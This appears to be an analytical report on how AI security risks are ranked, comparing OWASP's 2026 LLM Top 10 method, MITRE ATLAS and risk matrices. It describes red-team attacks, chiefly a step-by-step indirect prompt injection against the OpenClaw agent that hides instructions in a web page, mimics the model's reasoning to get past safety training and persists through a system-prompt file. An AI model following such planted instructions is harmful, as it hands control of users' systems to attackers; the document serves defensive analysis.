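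OWASP called hidden context exposure "system prompt leakage" in 2025. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and OWASP has extended the entry to other material that the model sees and the user doesn't, such as internal policies and tool descriptions. An attacker who extracts the exact names and formats of an assistant's tools can write a much more precise injection. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders will discover all of this material, so it should never contain a password.

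Vector and embedding weaknesses affect applications that search documents by meaning. These applications convert each document into a list of numbers called an embedding, then give the model the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. If two customers share a database and the search runs before the access check, one customer may learn something about the other's files from the number of results or the response time. The entry's scope did not change in 2026.

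Improper output handling means passing the model's output to another program without checking it. If a website displays generated text as a web page, the text may contain a script that runs in the visitor's browser. OWASP has added command-line terminals to the entry. It has also added chat windows that automatically load images from addresses in the output, because such an address can carry stolen data to an attacker.

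Two sources explain this last entry's fall from fifth to tenth differently. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that everything above it had become more urgent. HackerDNA, which sells security training, writes that OWASP moved it down because developers already know how to fix it. That is a sensible reason to change the order in which developers address risks, but an application that hasn't been fixed is no safer.

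### Where the agentic list takes over

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* lists goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents among its risks. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that call tools, carry memory from one session to the next and affect other systems.

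A chatbot that answers questions from a fixed manual belongs entirely to the LLM list. The email assistant from the scoring examples is harder to place, because one could describe it as an ordinary mail program with a model inside or as an agent with email tools. Respan notes that many real incidents lie on the boundary between the two lists and that OWASP recommends reading both.

The LLM list also blurs the boundary. Its third entry, excessive agency, is almost entirely about what a model can do with tools, and the 2026 text on prompt injection has a good deal about agents. A low rank for an agent problem on the LLM list therefore doesn't show that the problem is minor, because OWASP may cover most of it in the other document. Both lists are ranked, but they share no common scale, so third place on one can't be compared with third place on the other.

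### Routes, outcomes and design faults

Prompt injection, supply chain compromise and poisoning are routes of attack. Sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and unbounded consumption are mainly outcomes: a leak, a wrong answer that someone acts on, and a huge bill. Excessive agency, improper output handling and most vector weaknesses are design faults, which may stay in an application for years without causing harm. Hidden context exposure is partly an outcome, because it is a leak, and partly a way to help the next attack.

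A security team could accurately file the injected email that makes the assistant forward customer records under any of three entries. The attacker got in by prompt injection, the assistant could send the records without approval, which is excessive agency, and the result was sensitive information disclosure. If the attacker had first got the assistant to describe its tools, the incident would also fit a fourth entry, hidden context exposure.

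Ranking these entries is a little like ranking burglary, unlocked windows and stolen jewellery, which all deserve attention but may be parts of one event. For example, an owner who stops the assistant from sending mail to unknown addresses reduces the harm from prompt injection but doesn't prevent the injection itself.

OWASP acknowledges much of this in a diagram that comes with the 2026 list. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes the diagram as having entry routes in an outer ring, amplifiers in a middle ring and impacts at the centre. The amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. Dashed outlines mark the entries that belong to more than one layer, including all four amplifiers. A malicious tool, for example, can both start an attack and make it worse.

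Attacks in the diagram generally run from the outside to the centre. Defenders are supposed to plan in the opposite direction, starting with the impact they most need to avoid and working back to the routes that lead to it. Eric concludes that there is no standard answer to which of the ten entries a team should fix first. That is strange for a ranked list, but I think it follows from the diagram.

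### How OWASP decided the order

The 2023 and 2025 rankings rested on practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began, and that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to affect the ranking. Votes from hundreds of practitioners still counted for three quarters of the 2026 result, and incident data counted for the other quarter.

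The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The other 1,075, about 14 percent, did not affect the ranking. Leaving them out could distort the ranking if some kinds of attack produce vaguer reports than others. For example, a report that an assistant sent out private files for no known reason might well describe an unnoticed prompt injection.

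The project leaders gave the data a low weight so that one noisy year could not override the practitioners' collective judgment. That seems reasonable for a first attempt, especially given where the records came from. A vulnerability database lists flaws found in products, whether or not anyone has attacked them, while a harm database lists events that affected people. A count that combines the two mixes discovered flaws with actual harm, so the result depends on how many records came from each source.

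This mixture probably raises misinformation's rank on incidents. People can readily report a chatbot's dangerous advice to a harm database, but a wrong answer is seldom a flaw in a particular software version that would receive a CVE. If the project had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might have ranked much lower on incidents.

The classifiers also add uncertainty. OWASP distinguishes misinformation, where the output is wrong, from improper output handling, where another program uses the output unsafely. A short public report of a coding assistant that wrote a dangerous command may fit both categories. ReversingLabs and Invicti describe the classification but do not give its error rate or explain whether an incident with several causes counted once or several times.

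The vote and the incident data differed most on two entries. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it would have been near the top by incident count. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation came seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

HackerDNA attributes most of the movement in the 2026 list to the new method, but the earlier editions give some reason for doubt. Eight of the entries date back to 2023. They moved by an average of 2.25 places between 2023 and 2025, when OWASP used no incident data, and by an average of 2.0 places between 2025 and 2026. Practitioners may have changed their minds again, and separating that effect from the effect of the new method would require the order that the 2026 vote alone would have produced.

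### What the blend can't be

The weights of three quarters and one quarter suggest an obvious calculation, which is to average each entry's two ranks. It gives the wrong list:

| Rank in the vote | Rank on incidents | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.00 |

A lower average means a higher rank. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents, so its average is at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure placed similarly in the vote and the incident data. If it came second or third in both, its average would be about 2 or 3, and it should have ranked first.

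The reported sizes of the disagreements are also hard to explain as simple differences in rank. Invicti and Respan both describe misinformation as the widest gap on the list, but prompt injection fell at least ten places, from first to eleventh or lower. Misinformation's two ranks would therefore have to be at least eleven places apart, such as twelfth in the vote and first on incidents. This is possible if OWASP considered at least twelve candidates, but the project may instead have measured the gaps in some other way.

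OWASP may have combined points. Suppose prompt injection got 95 points out of 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while disclosure got 70 and 60. With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, prompt injection would come first, with 72.5 points to 67.5. If it had received only 80 points in the vote, its total would be 61.25 and it would fall behind disclosure. The result therefore depends on the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote, which ranks don't show.

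With points, each source's influence also depends on how widely its scores are spread. If voters gave every entry between 60 and 70 points while the incident scores ran from 0 to 100, the vote could separate two entries by at most 7.5 points in the total, and the incident scores by up to 25. The incident scores would then decide most of the order despite having a nominal weight of one quarter.

The project leaders say a quarter-weight can shift an entry by "a tier" when the gap between vote and evidence is wide. ReversingLabs and Invicti report the weights but give neither a formula nor the size of a tier. It is also unclear why prompt injection did not move at all despite such a wide gap. Its lead in the vote may have been enormous, or the project may have discounted its low incident count because it had an explanation for it.

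According to ReversingLabs, the balance of vote and data determines every final ranking, but Invicti says prompt injection kept the top spot mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low count. If Invicti is right, an untested argument decided first place, rather than just commenting on a result the weights had already produced.

### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation that security teams work so hard against these attacks that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If OWASP is right, the low count shows that the defenses are working, and incidents would increase if teams relaxed them.

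A town with good flood barriers has few floods, but it still needs the barriers. Similarly, a low count of successful attacks can reflect either strong defences or a lack of interest from attackers. If attackers make 10,000 attempts and defences stop 99.9 percent, ten succeed. If attackers make only 20 attempts and half succeed, the total is also ten. A database of successful attacks would show the same count in both cases.

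Some of OWASP's other statements make it harder to believe that defences are strong. HackerDNA reports that the 2026 guidance on prompt injection begins with an admission that no reliable prevention exists. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP's explanation could still hold if teams prevent the damage rather than the injection, by limiting what a fooled model can reach. This is consistent with the advice that runs through the whole list, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". But it needs evidence that most applications limit permissions and include approval steps, and the promotion of excessive agency to third place suggests that many do not.

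Prompt injection may also have a low count because public reports tend to describe the outcome of an attack rather than the method. If an injected email makes an assistant leak customer records, a classifier may file the case under sensitive information disclosure. The count would then be low even if prompt injection always worked, and defences would not be the reason. Victims may also fail to notice an injection, or fix it without telling anyone.

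Evidence could separate these explanations:

- Logs from many applications would show how often people attempt injections. Very few attempts would count heavily against the "defense effect", since there would be little for the defences to stop.
- Authorised testers could attack a representative sample of applications. If they usually succeeded and did real damage, good defences could not explain the low count.
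- Incident rates could be compared between well-defended and poorly defended applications that attract similar attackers. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended ones should suffer many more incidents. Equal rates would be a serious problem for its explanation.
- Reviewers could reread a sample of the incidents filed under disclosure and excessive agency and look for an injection at the start. Finding many would show that classification lowered the count.

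The last check looks the easiest, because the project already has the records. The passages that Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine quote contain no results from such checks. Until someone supplies them, the "defense effect" is a plausible hypothesis, but using it freely is risky because it could justify a high rank for almost any favoured risk with few recorded incidents. Companies also spend heavily on protecting confidential data, yet OWASP finds that the incident record for disclosure matches the vote. OWASP would need to explain why defences hide one problem but not the other.

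If the explanation is correct, first place for prompt injection would reflect the risk without working defences, whereas the incident count for misinformation reflects what goes wrong with today's defences in place. Both are useful to know, but a list that mixes them doesn't rank risks by a single measure.

Invicti considers misinformation's rise of two places "probably still conservative", but this assumes that its high incident count is a good guide to risk. Incident counts don't show how many applications were exposed, so they don't give the likelihood of an incident in any one application. They also count an engineer's three wasted hours and a dangerous medical answer as one incident each. Voters may have underestimated misinformation, as OWASP believes, or they may have thought that most cases do little harm.

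### What a rank means for one application

Many practitioners consider the problems on the list important for language-model applications in general, and public records give some support for this. The list is therefore a good source of questions for an application's owner. An owner who has only worried about rude chatbot answers may learn from it that a model can also run up a ruinous bill or leak one customer's files to another.

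The OWASP list is an ordinal scale, so it shows the order of the risks but not how far apart they are. Prompt injection would rank first and sensitive information disclosure second whether the gap between them was large or small. The list also doesn't estimate the probability that a particular application will be attacked this year.

An application's design can make much of OWASP's ranking irrelevant. Excessive agency, however high OWASP ranks it, poses little risk to a public chatbot that answers from a fixed text, has no tools and stores no private data. But if that chatbot could give false instructions about medicines, misinformation should come first. Respan suggests naming the feature that makes each entry possible, such as a document search for vector weaknesses or a set of tools for excessive agency. If an owner can't find one, either the entry doesn't apply or the inventory is incomplete.

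Anyone who can use an application can test it for prompt injection, but testing for supply chain compromise or poisoning requires access to the build process and data sources. An outside tester who finds nothing under those two entries may have lacked the access to check, so Respan advises reporting such entries as untested. Public incident records have a similar gap, because nobody reports a backdoored model that hasn't been detected.

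Working down the list in order can also waste effort, because one defence often covers several entries. Eric reviewed OWASP's recommended defences and found that those for six of the ten entries relied on giving the model fewer permissions, checking access outside the model, and validating its output. Supply chain and poisoning mostly need checks on where data and models come from. Unbounded consumption needs spending limits, and misinformation needs a person or tool to verify the answers. A team could make progress on six entries with one project while doing little about the fourth and fifth.

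Owners should record the edition as well as the number. LLM06 was excessive agency in OWASP's 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so someone reading an old audit finding that gives only the number can easily look into the wrong problem. The 2026 edition has an appendix that links its entries to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS. This helps readers match entries across frameworks, but it doesn't make the ranks more specific to any one company.

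A known flaw in software a company uses can matter more than its category's rank on the list. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, but HackerDNA notes that OWASP's entry cites flaws in two document search products, Milvus and RAGFlow, both with CVSS scores of 9.3. A company that runs an affected version of Milvus on a server open to the internet should probably fix the flaw today.

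## What does MITRE ATLAS cover, and can it be used to rank?

MITRE ATLAS sorts its entries by what an attacker is trying to do at each stage, so a security team can follow an attack from the first search for information to the final damage. ATLAS does not rank the entries, but MITRE suggests using parts of the catalogue to decide which threats to deal with first, and some users have added their own scores.

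MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, information about attacks on machine learning used to be scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors created the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS the next year. Of the 16 tactics in the launch version, 14 came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

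### Tactics, techniques and case studies

A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into the system, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Prompt injection, for instance, can be direct, indirect or "triggered", meaning that the planted instructions take effect only after a later event. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which MITRE (2023) describes as security concepts and types of technology that can stop an attack from succeeding. Each case study describes one attack or test as a sequence of techniques.

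The matrix has a column for each tactic. Here are thirteen of the sixteen, with an example of a technique for each:

| Tactic | Example technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Reads published research on weaknesses in the kind of model the target uses |
| Resource Development | Publish Poisoned Datasets | Puts tampered training data where the victim may download it |
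| Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Gets in through a model, dataset or program that the victim takes from others |
| AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access | Sends queries to the model through its normal interface |
| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection | Gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants instructions in an agent's memory so that they keep working |
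| Defense Evasion | Evade AI Model | Alters an input so that a model used as a filter lets it through |
| Credential Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads passwords and keys in an agent's settings |
| Discovery | Discover AI Model Family | Works out which kind of model the target runs |
| Collection | Data from AI Services | Gathers documents that the AI service can reach |
| AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model | Builds a stand-in for the target model to practise on |
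| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Extracts private data or the model itself through queries |
| Impact | Erode AI Model Integrity | Degrades the model until its owner can't rely on it |

The other three are privilege escalation (gaining more permissions), lateral movement (getting from one system to another) and command and control (sending orders to compromised systems).

Only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are unique to ATLAS. CyberDefenders illustrates them with a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks its own company's systems to test them. The team targeted a model that allocated cloud computing resources, querying it until they could build a working copy. They then used the copy to find inputs it mishandled, and those inputs made the real model approve requests it should have refused. They never touched the code, so a catalogue of network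 attacks would have covered very little of what they did.

### How the catalogue has grown

ATLAS has grown quickly since its launch, especially in the past year:

| | June 2021 | September 2025 (5.0.0) | November 2025 (5.1.0) | May 2026 (2026.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 84 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 56 | about 69 |
| Mitigations | – | 26 | 32 | 35 |
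| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 42 | 57 |

The September figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. The May figures for tactics and techniques come from MITRE's data file (2026), and those for case studies come from CyberDefenders.

The figure of 35 mitigations comes from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. Its count of 170 techniques includes sub-techniques. ATLAS grew by about half in the eight months after September 2025, but comparing 170 with the 66 techniques listed then would suggest it had more than doubled. It is still much smaller than ATT&CK, whose section on company networks alone has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

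Much of ATLAS's growth concerns AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, after working with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. It also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announces a move to monthly releases. It attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies to the latest phase of a project with sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks.

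This growth shows where contributors have been looking, which may not be where attackers do the most damage. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found gaps in ATLAS's coverage of harmful content, attacks that use several kinds of media, and the coordination of agents. It also criticised ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. MITRE has added more agent techniques since then, but it still builds the catalogue from evidence. An area with few entries may therefore be safe, or nobody may have documented the attacks on it.

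### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can act on their computers without constant supervision, and users can extend it with downloadable "skills". The *OpenClaw Investigation* (MITRE, 2026) analyses four attacks by researchers, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026.

In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services and, by typing into the chat window, take full control of the agent's isolated environment. The second was a poisoned skill on OpenClaw's public marketplace. Its makers exploited flaws in the site to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The third was a web link that let an attacker run commands on the computer of anyone who clicked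 it. It is the only one of the four for which MITRE gives a CVE.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, carried out the fourth attack. MITRE's record of it, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, has 18 steps and 17 techniques. Without some of the preparation, the chain looks like this:

1. The researchers learn how OpenClaw separates users' messages from other text that it gives to the model (Discovery).
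2. They write instructions for the agent and hide them in a web page (Resource Development).
3. The victim mistakes the page's address for an official OpenClaw one (Defense Evasion).
4. The victim asks the agent to summarise the page, and the agent fetches it (Initial Access).
5. The agent follows the hidden instructions, which is an indirect prompt injection (Execution).
6. Part of the hidden text imitates the model's own reasoning and so gets past its safety training (Defense Evasion).
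7. A script that the agent has run adds new instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt (Persistence).
8. The next time the victim talks to the agent, it follows the added instructions (Execution), which then affect every new conversation (Persistence).
9. The agent fetches orders from the researchers' server and carries them out (Command and Control).
10. The victim can no longer trust the agent to do as it is told (Impact).

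The attack doesn't strictly follow the matrix's order, since execution comes both before and after persistence. The chain is useful to a defender because each step is a chance to stop the attack, which a single severity score for the whole attack wouldn't show. If the agent had needed approval to run a script, the researchers might have got no further than step 6.

MITRE also graphed all four attacks to find the techniques they shared, and names prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. In three of the four attacks, for example, the attacker's text steered the agent. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these shared techniques "chokepoint techniques".

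Chokepoints are a sensible place to put defences. A rule that keeps an agent from using powerful tools in response to untrusted text could interrupt several attacks at once, and MITRE lists such a rule among its mitigations. But for changes to the agent's configuration, MITRE's table lists the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation".

The word "likeliest" in Sundar's title is harder to justify. Suppose an agent has four weaknesses, three of which involve prompt injection. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of succeeding through each of those three this year, the chance of at least one success is about 3 percent. If the fourth weakness is a reused password with a 20 percent chance, it is the likeliest way in, even though it appears on only one path. A graph of attack paths shows how many attacks a defence might block, but predicting which attack to expect requires the probability of each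 path, which four research projects from ten days can't supply.

### A catalogue without likelihood or impact

MITRE doesn't give ATLAS techniques a likelihood or an impact. Anyone who wants to calculate risk from the catalogue has to find both elsewhere.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows the same problem with ATT&CK. It uses ATT&CK's tactics and techniques as the steps of an attack, but the probabilities are its own. It estimates that reconnaissance and resource development succeed about 100 percent of the time, so it doesn't break those tactics down further.

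Such a model multiplies the steps' chances of success, as in the earlier example of estimating likelihood. Each figure has to be the chance that a step succeeds, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Doubling any one figure doubles the result, so an analyst can choose the right steps from MITRE ATLAS and still get a badly wrong answer by misjudging one of the chances.

### What the maturity label measures

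The closest thing to a grade in ATLAS is a label called technique maturity, which MITRE introduced in version 5.0.0. It has three levels:

- **Feasible:** somebody has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a similar exercise has shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter present a new filter for these labels as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE goes further and calls maturity "a proxy for real-world likelihood". Once criminals have used a technique, defenders know that somebody found it worth the effort, and other criminals may copy it. A team that knew nothing else about two techniques could reasonably worry more about the one labelled Realized.

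But the label is an ordinal scale of evidence, which can differ a lot from likelihood. One incident is enough for Realized, so a technique used once ten years ago gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. In 2016, for instance, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abuse, and the company withdrew it within about a day. The likelihood of that attack is zero for a chatbot that never learns from its users.

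The label can also be too low. A cheap, easy attack stays at Feasible or Demonstrated until somebody catches an attacker using it and reports the incident. This is a particular problem for hard-to-notice attacks, such as a backdoor in a downloaded model. The label also depends on which techniques interest researchers, because a few of them can move a new technique to Demonstrated within days.

Maturity also doesn't measure harm. MITRE's OpenClaw table lists destroying data through an agent's tools as Demonstrated and stealing data through them as Realized, but a company without backups might fear the destruction far more. The same table lists prompt injection as Demonstrated and the compromise of AI software in the supply chain as Realized. Sorting by maturity would therefore put supply-chain compromise above prompt injection, the reverse of OWASP's order. This doesn't show that OWASP is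 wrong, since its ranking isn't meant to measure how well documented an attack is.

### Counting incidents and exercises

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as either an incident or an exercise, and the difference matters to a team trying to estimate likelihoods by counting how often each technique appears. CyberDefenders describes the cases as "real attacks on real systems", but its opening example is a test Microsoft ran on itself.

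Among ten of the better-known cases, four are real attacks: the abuse of Tay, a fraud of over $77 million against a tax authority's facial recognition system, a supply-chain attack on the software library PyTorch, and SesameOp, in which unknown attackers misused an OpenAI service. The other six are the Microsoft test, a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 model by researchers at Brown University, and the four OpenClaw cases. Prompt injection would come first in a count of all ten, with three cases, but would have none if the team counted only the real attacks.

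Ten hand-picked cases can't establish the proportions for all 57. But the pattern resembles the disagreement in OWASP's data, where practitioners ranked prompt injection first but it didn't make the top ten in the incident records. Practitioners may rank it highly because they read a lot of research, and researchers like to study prompt injection. Criminals may also be slow to adopt it.

Counting steps instead of cases makes the imbalance worse. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* gives the number of steps for three of the ten cases, and its page on the HiddenLayer attack gives a fourth:

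| Case | MITRE's label | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Incident | 1 |
| PyTorch | Incident | 3 |
| GPT-2 replication | Exercise | 5 |
| HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw | Exercise | 18 |

The two exercises account for 23 of the 27 steps, and the two incidents for the other four. This is understandable, because researchers know everything they did, whereas investigators of a real attack have to reconstruct it from the traces that remain. A ranking by number of steps would therefore mostly reflect how thoroughly people documented each case. PromptRiskDB calls Resource Development the "dominant" tactic in the HiddenLayer case because it accounts for five steps, although none of those steps harmed the victim by itself.

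Exercises are a problem partly because red teams behave differently from criminals. Expel's *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?* compares the two using the security company's own records of attacks on cloud systems. Initial access and privilege escalation stood out in the red teams' activity compared with that of real attackers. The difference may not carry over to AI, since these were ordinary computer systems, but it is a reason to be careful with any count that mixes the two groups.

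The counts also depend on how cases enter the catalogue. Companies submit them and MITRE decides which to accept. When Trend Micro announced its own submission in 2025, it wrote that MITRE had accepted only 31 cases since 2020 and stressed that its own was the first of its kind. Contributors have good reason to submit something new, and much less reason to submit another ordinary prompt injection. This suits a catalogue of methods, which needs only one good example of each, but it makes common attacks look rarer than they are.

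*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a larger public index with more than 7,000 entries, avoids some of this selection. Each entry is tagged with categories from ATLAS and both OWASP lists. The index would give steadier counts than 57 case studies, but like other public records, it leaves out undetected attacks.

Even a perfect count of techniques wouldn't show which attackers are dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK to classify a year of real attacks in which people used AI as a tool, and reports patterns that challenge the common assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques pose a greater risk.

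### Why scores don't transfer between OWASP and ATLAS

Since both lists cover attacks on language models, it is tempting to take a rank or score from OWASP and attach it to the matching ATLAS technique. The trouble is that there is seldom a single match. Going by their definitions, three OWASP entries correspond to ATLAS techniques roughly like this:

| ATLAS technique | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency |
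|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Yes | | |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Yes | | |
| Data from AI Services | | Yes | |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | | Yes | |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | | Yes | Yes |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | | | Yes |

Each OWASP entry covers several techniques, and one technique belongs to two entries, disclosure and excessive agency. It occurs when the email assistant from the earlier examples forwards customer records to an outsider. If the company had scored disclosure 9 and excessive agency 6, the technique could get a 9, a 6 or something in between, and neither list gives a reason to choose one over the others.

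Some categories in each list have no counterpart in the other. OWASP's misinformation entry includes errors a model makes without being attacked, which don't fit ATLAS's catalogue of attackers' methods. ATLAS has techniques for reconnaissance, such as scanning a target's systems, that match none of OWASP's ten risks.

A single score for an ATLAS technique can be wrong for some of the threats the technique covers. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the project's developers and users, sorts threats by ATLAS category and rates their likelihood and impact. It lists two threats under the technique for compromised AI software. It rates the publication of a malicious skill as high likelihood and critical impact, for a risk level of Critical. The other threat concerns skill updates, which the draft proposes to protect with signing and fixed version numbers. It rates that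 threat as low likelihood and high impact, for a risk level of Medium.

OpenClaw also gives different risk levels to threats with the same likelihood and impact, a problem unrelated to ATLAS. Credential theft and the execution of an attacker's commands both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but the first is rated Critical and the second High. Two other threats both have high likelihood and medium impact, but one is rated High and the other Medium. The contributors may have had good reasons for these differences, but the likelihood and impact ratings don't show them.

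## Does likelihood times impact put risks in the right order?

OpenClaw's contributors graded each threat separately for likelihood and impact. People often combine such grades in a risk matrix, a grid like the one in OWASP Risk Rating. Many organisations number the grades from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so scores range from 1 to 25.

Suppose a bank uses this method for two risks:

| Risk | Chance per year | Likelihood grade | Loss | Impact grade | Score | Expected loss |
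|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2 | $100 million | 5 | 10 | $1 million |
| B | 50% | 4 | $100,000 | 3 | 12 | $50,000 |

B has the higher score, so the bank deals with it first, although A's expected loss is twenty times greater. B might be a chatbot that promises customers refunds they aren't owed, and A might be a compromised model that harms many customers at once. Expected loss may even understate A's importance, because a $100 million loss could ruin the bank.

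Multiplying the grades puts risks in the wrong order because the grades grow much more slowly than the quantities they represent. The loss increases a thousandfold from grade 3 to grade 5, but the grade increases by only two thirds. Multiplication also favours risks with two middling grades over risks with one high and one low grade. If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, a risk with grades 1 and 5 would have ten times the expected loss of a risk with grades 2 and 3, but the first would score 5 and the second 6.

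Adding the grades works better on scales like these, since each extra point means a tenfold larger expected loss. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), car manufacturers following the ISO 26262 safety standard add grades for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales. But the steps have to be the same size on every scale. On the bank's scales, a step in impact multiplies the loss by about 32 on average, while a step in likelihood multiplies the probability by about 7. If the bank added its grades, A and B would tie at 7.

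### Cox's results

A grid that uses only words can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example about a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", but each small spill is "negligible", which makes the risk Medium, while the weekly spill is at least "marginal", which makes it High. Yet the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

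The example comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, whose work started much of the modern criticism of risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argues that a typical matrix has poor resolution, meaning it can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent.

A two-by-two grid shows where the problem comes from. Probability and impact each run from 0 to 1, and a risk is rated Low if both are below 0.5, High if both are above it, and Medium otherwise. The product of probability and impact is then at most 0.25 for a Low risk, between 0 and 0.5 for a Medium one, and between 0.25 and 1 for a High one. The ratings guarantee which of two risks is larger only when one is Low and the other is High. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, this is true of one pair in eight.

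This test is strict, because a comparison can be right without being guaranteed. With the same even spread, a Medium risk is larger than a Low one about 83 percent of the time.

Cox calls giving the same rating to very different risks range compression. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives an example. If the top impact category starts at $20 million, a loss of that size gets the same grade as a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP. The grade also leaves out the assessor's uncertainty, because somebody who thinks the chance of an attack is between 0.1 and 50 percent still has to choose one row.

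Cox's most surprising result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. On the same 2 by 2 grid, suppose the probability of every risk is 0.75 minus its impact:

| Impact | Probability | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

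Suppose likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. They can't both exceed 0.5, so no risk is rated High. A risk is rated Low when both numbers are below 0.5, which puts the impact between 0.25 and 0.5 and the product above 0.125. A risk is rated Medium when one number is above 0.5, and the product is then below 0.125. Every Medium risk is therefore smaller than every Low one, and a team deciding which of the two is larger would do better to toss a coin. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

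The frequency and severity of real risks are often negatively correlated, though not perfectly. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious events, which makes those events rarer. They tested Cox's result on twelve infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood, whose frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81.

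The matrix did better than Cox's example might suggest. Every infection in the medium category had a larger calculated risk than any in the low category, although the risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found reversals only when they added invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. However, none of the real infections reached the two highest categories, which left few chances for error. The researchers had also used logarithmic scales, which probably helped.

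### What a consistent matrix looks like

Cox also worked out which matrices avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains his three conditions. One, weak consistency, requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Another, betweenness, requires a risk to pass through an intermediate category if increases in both likelihood and impact move it from the bottom category to the top.

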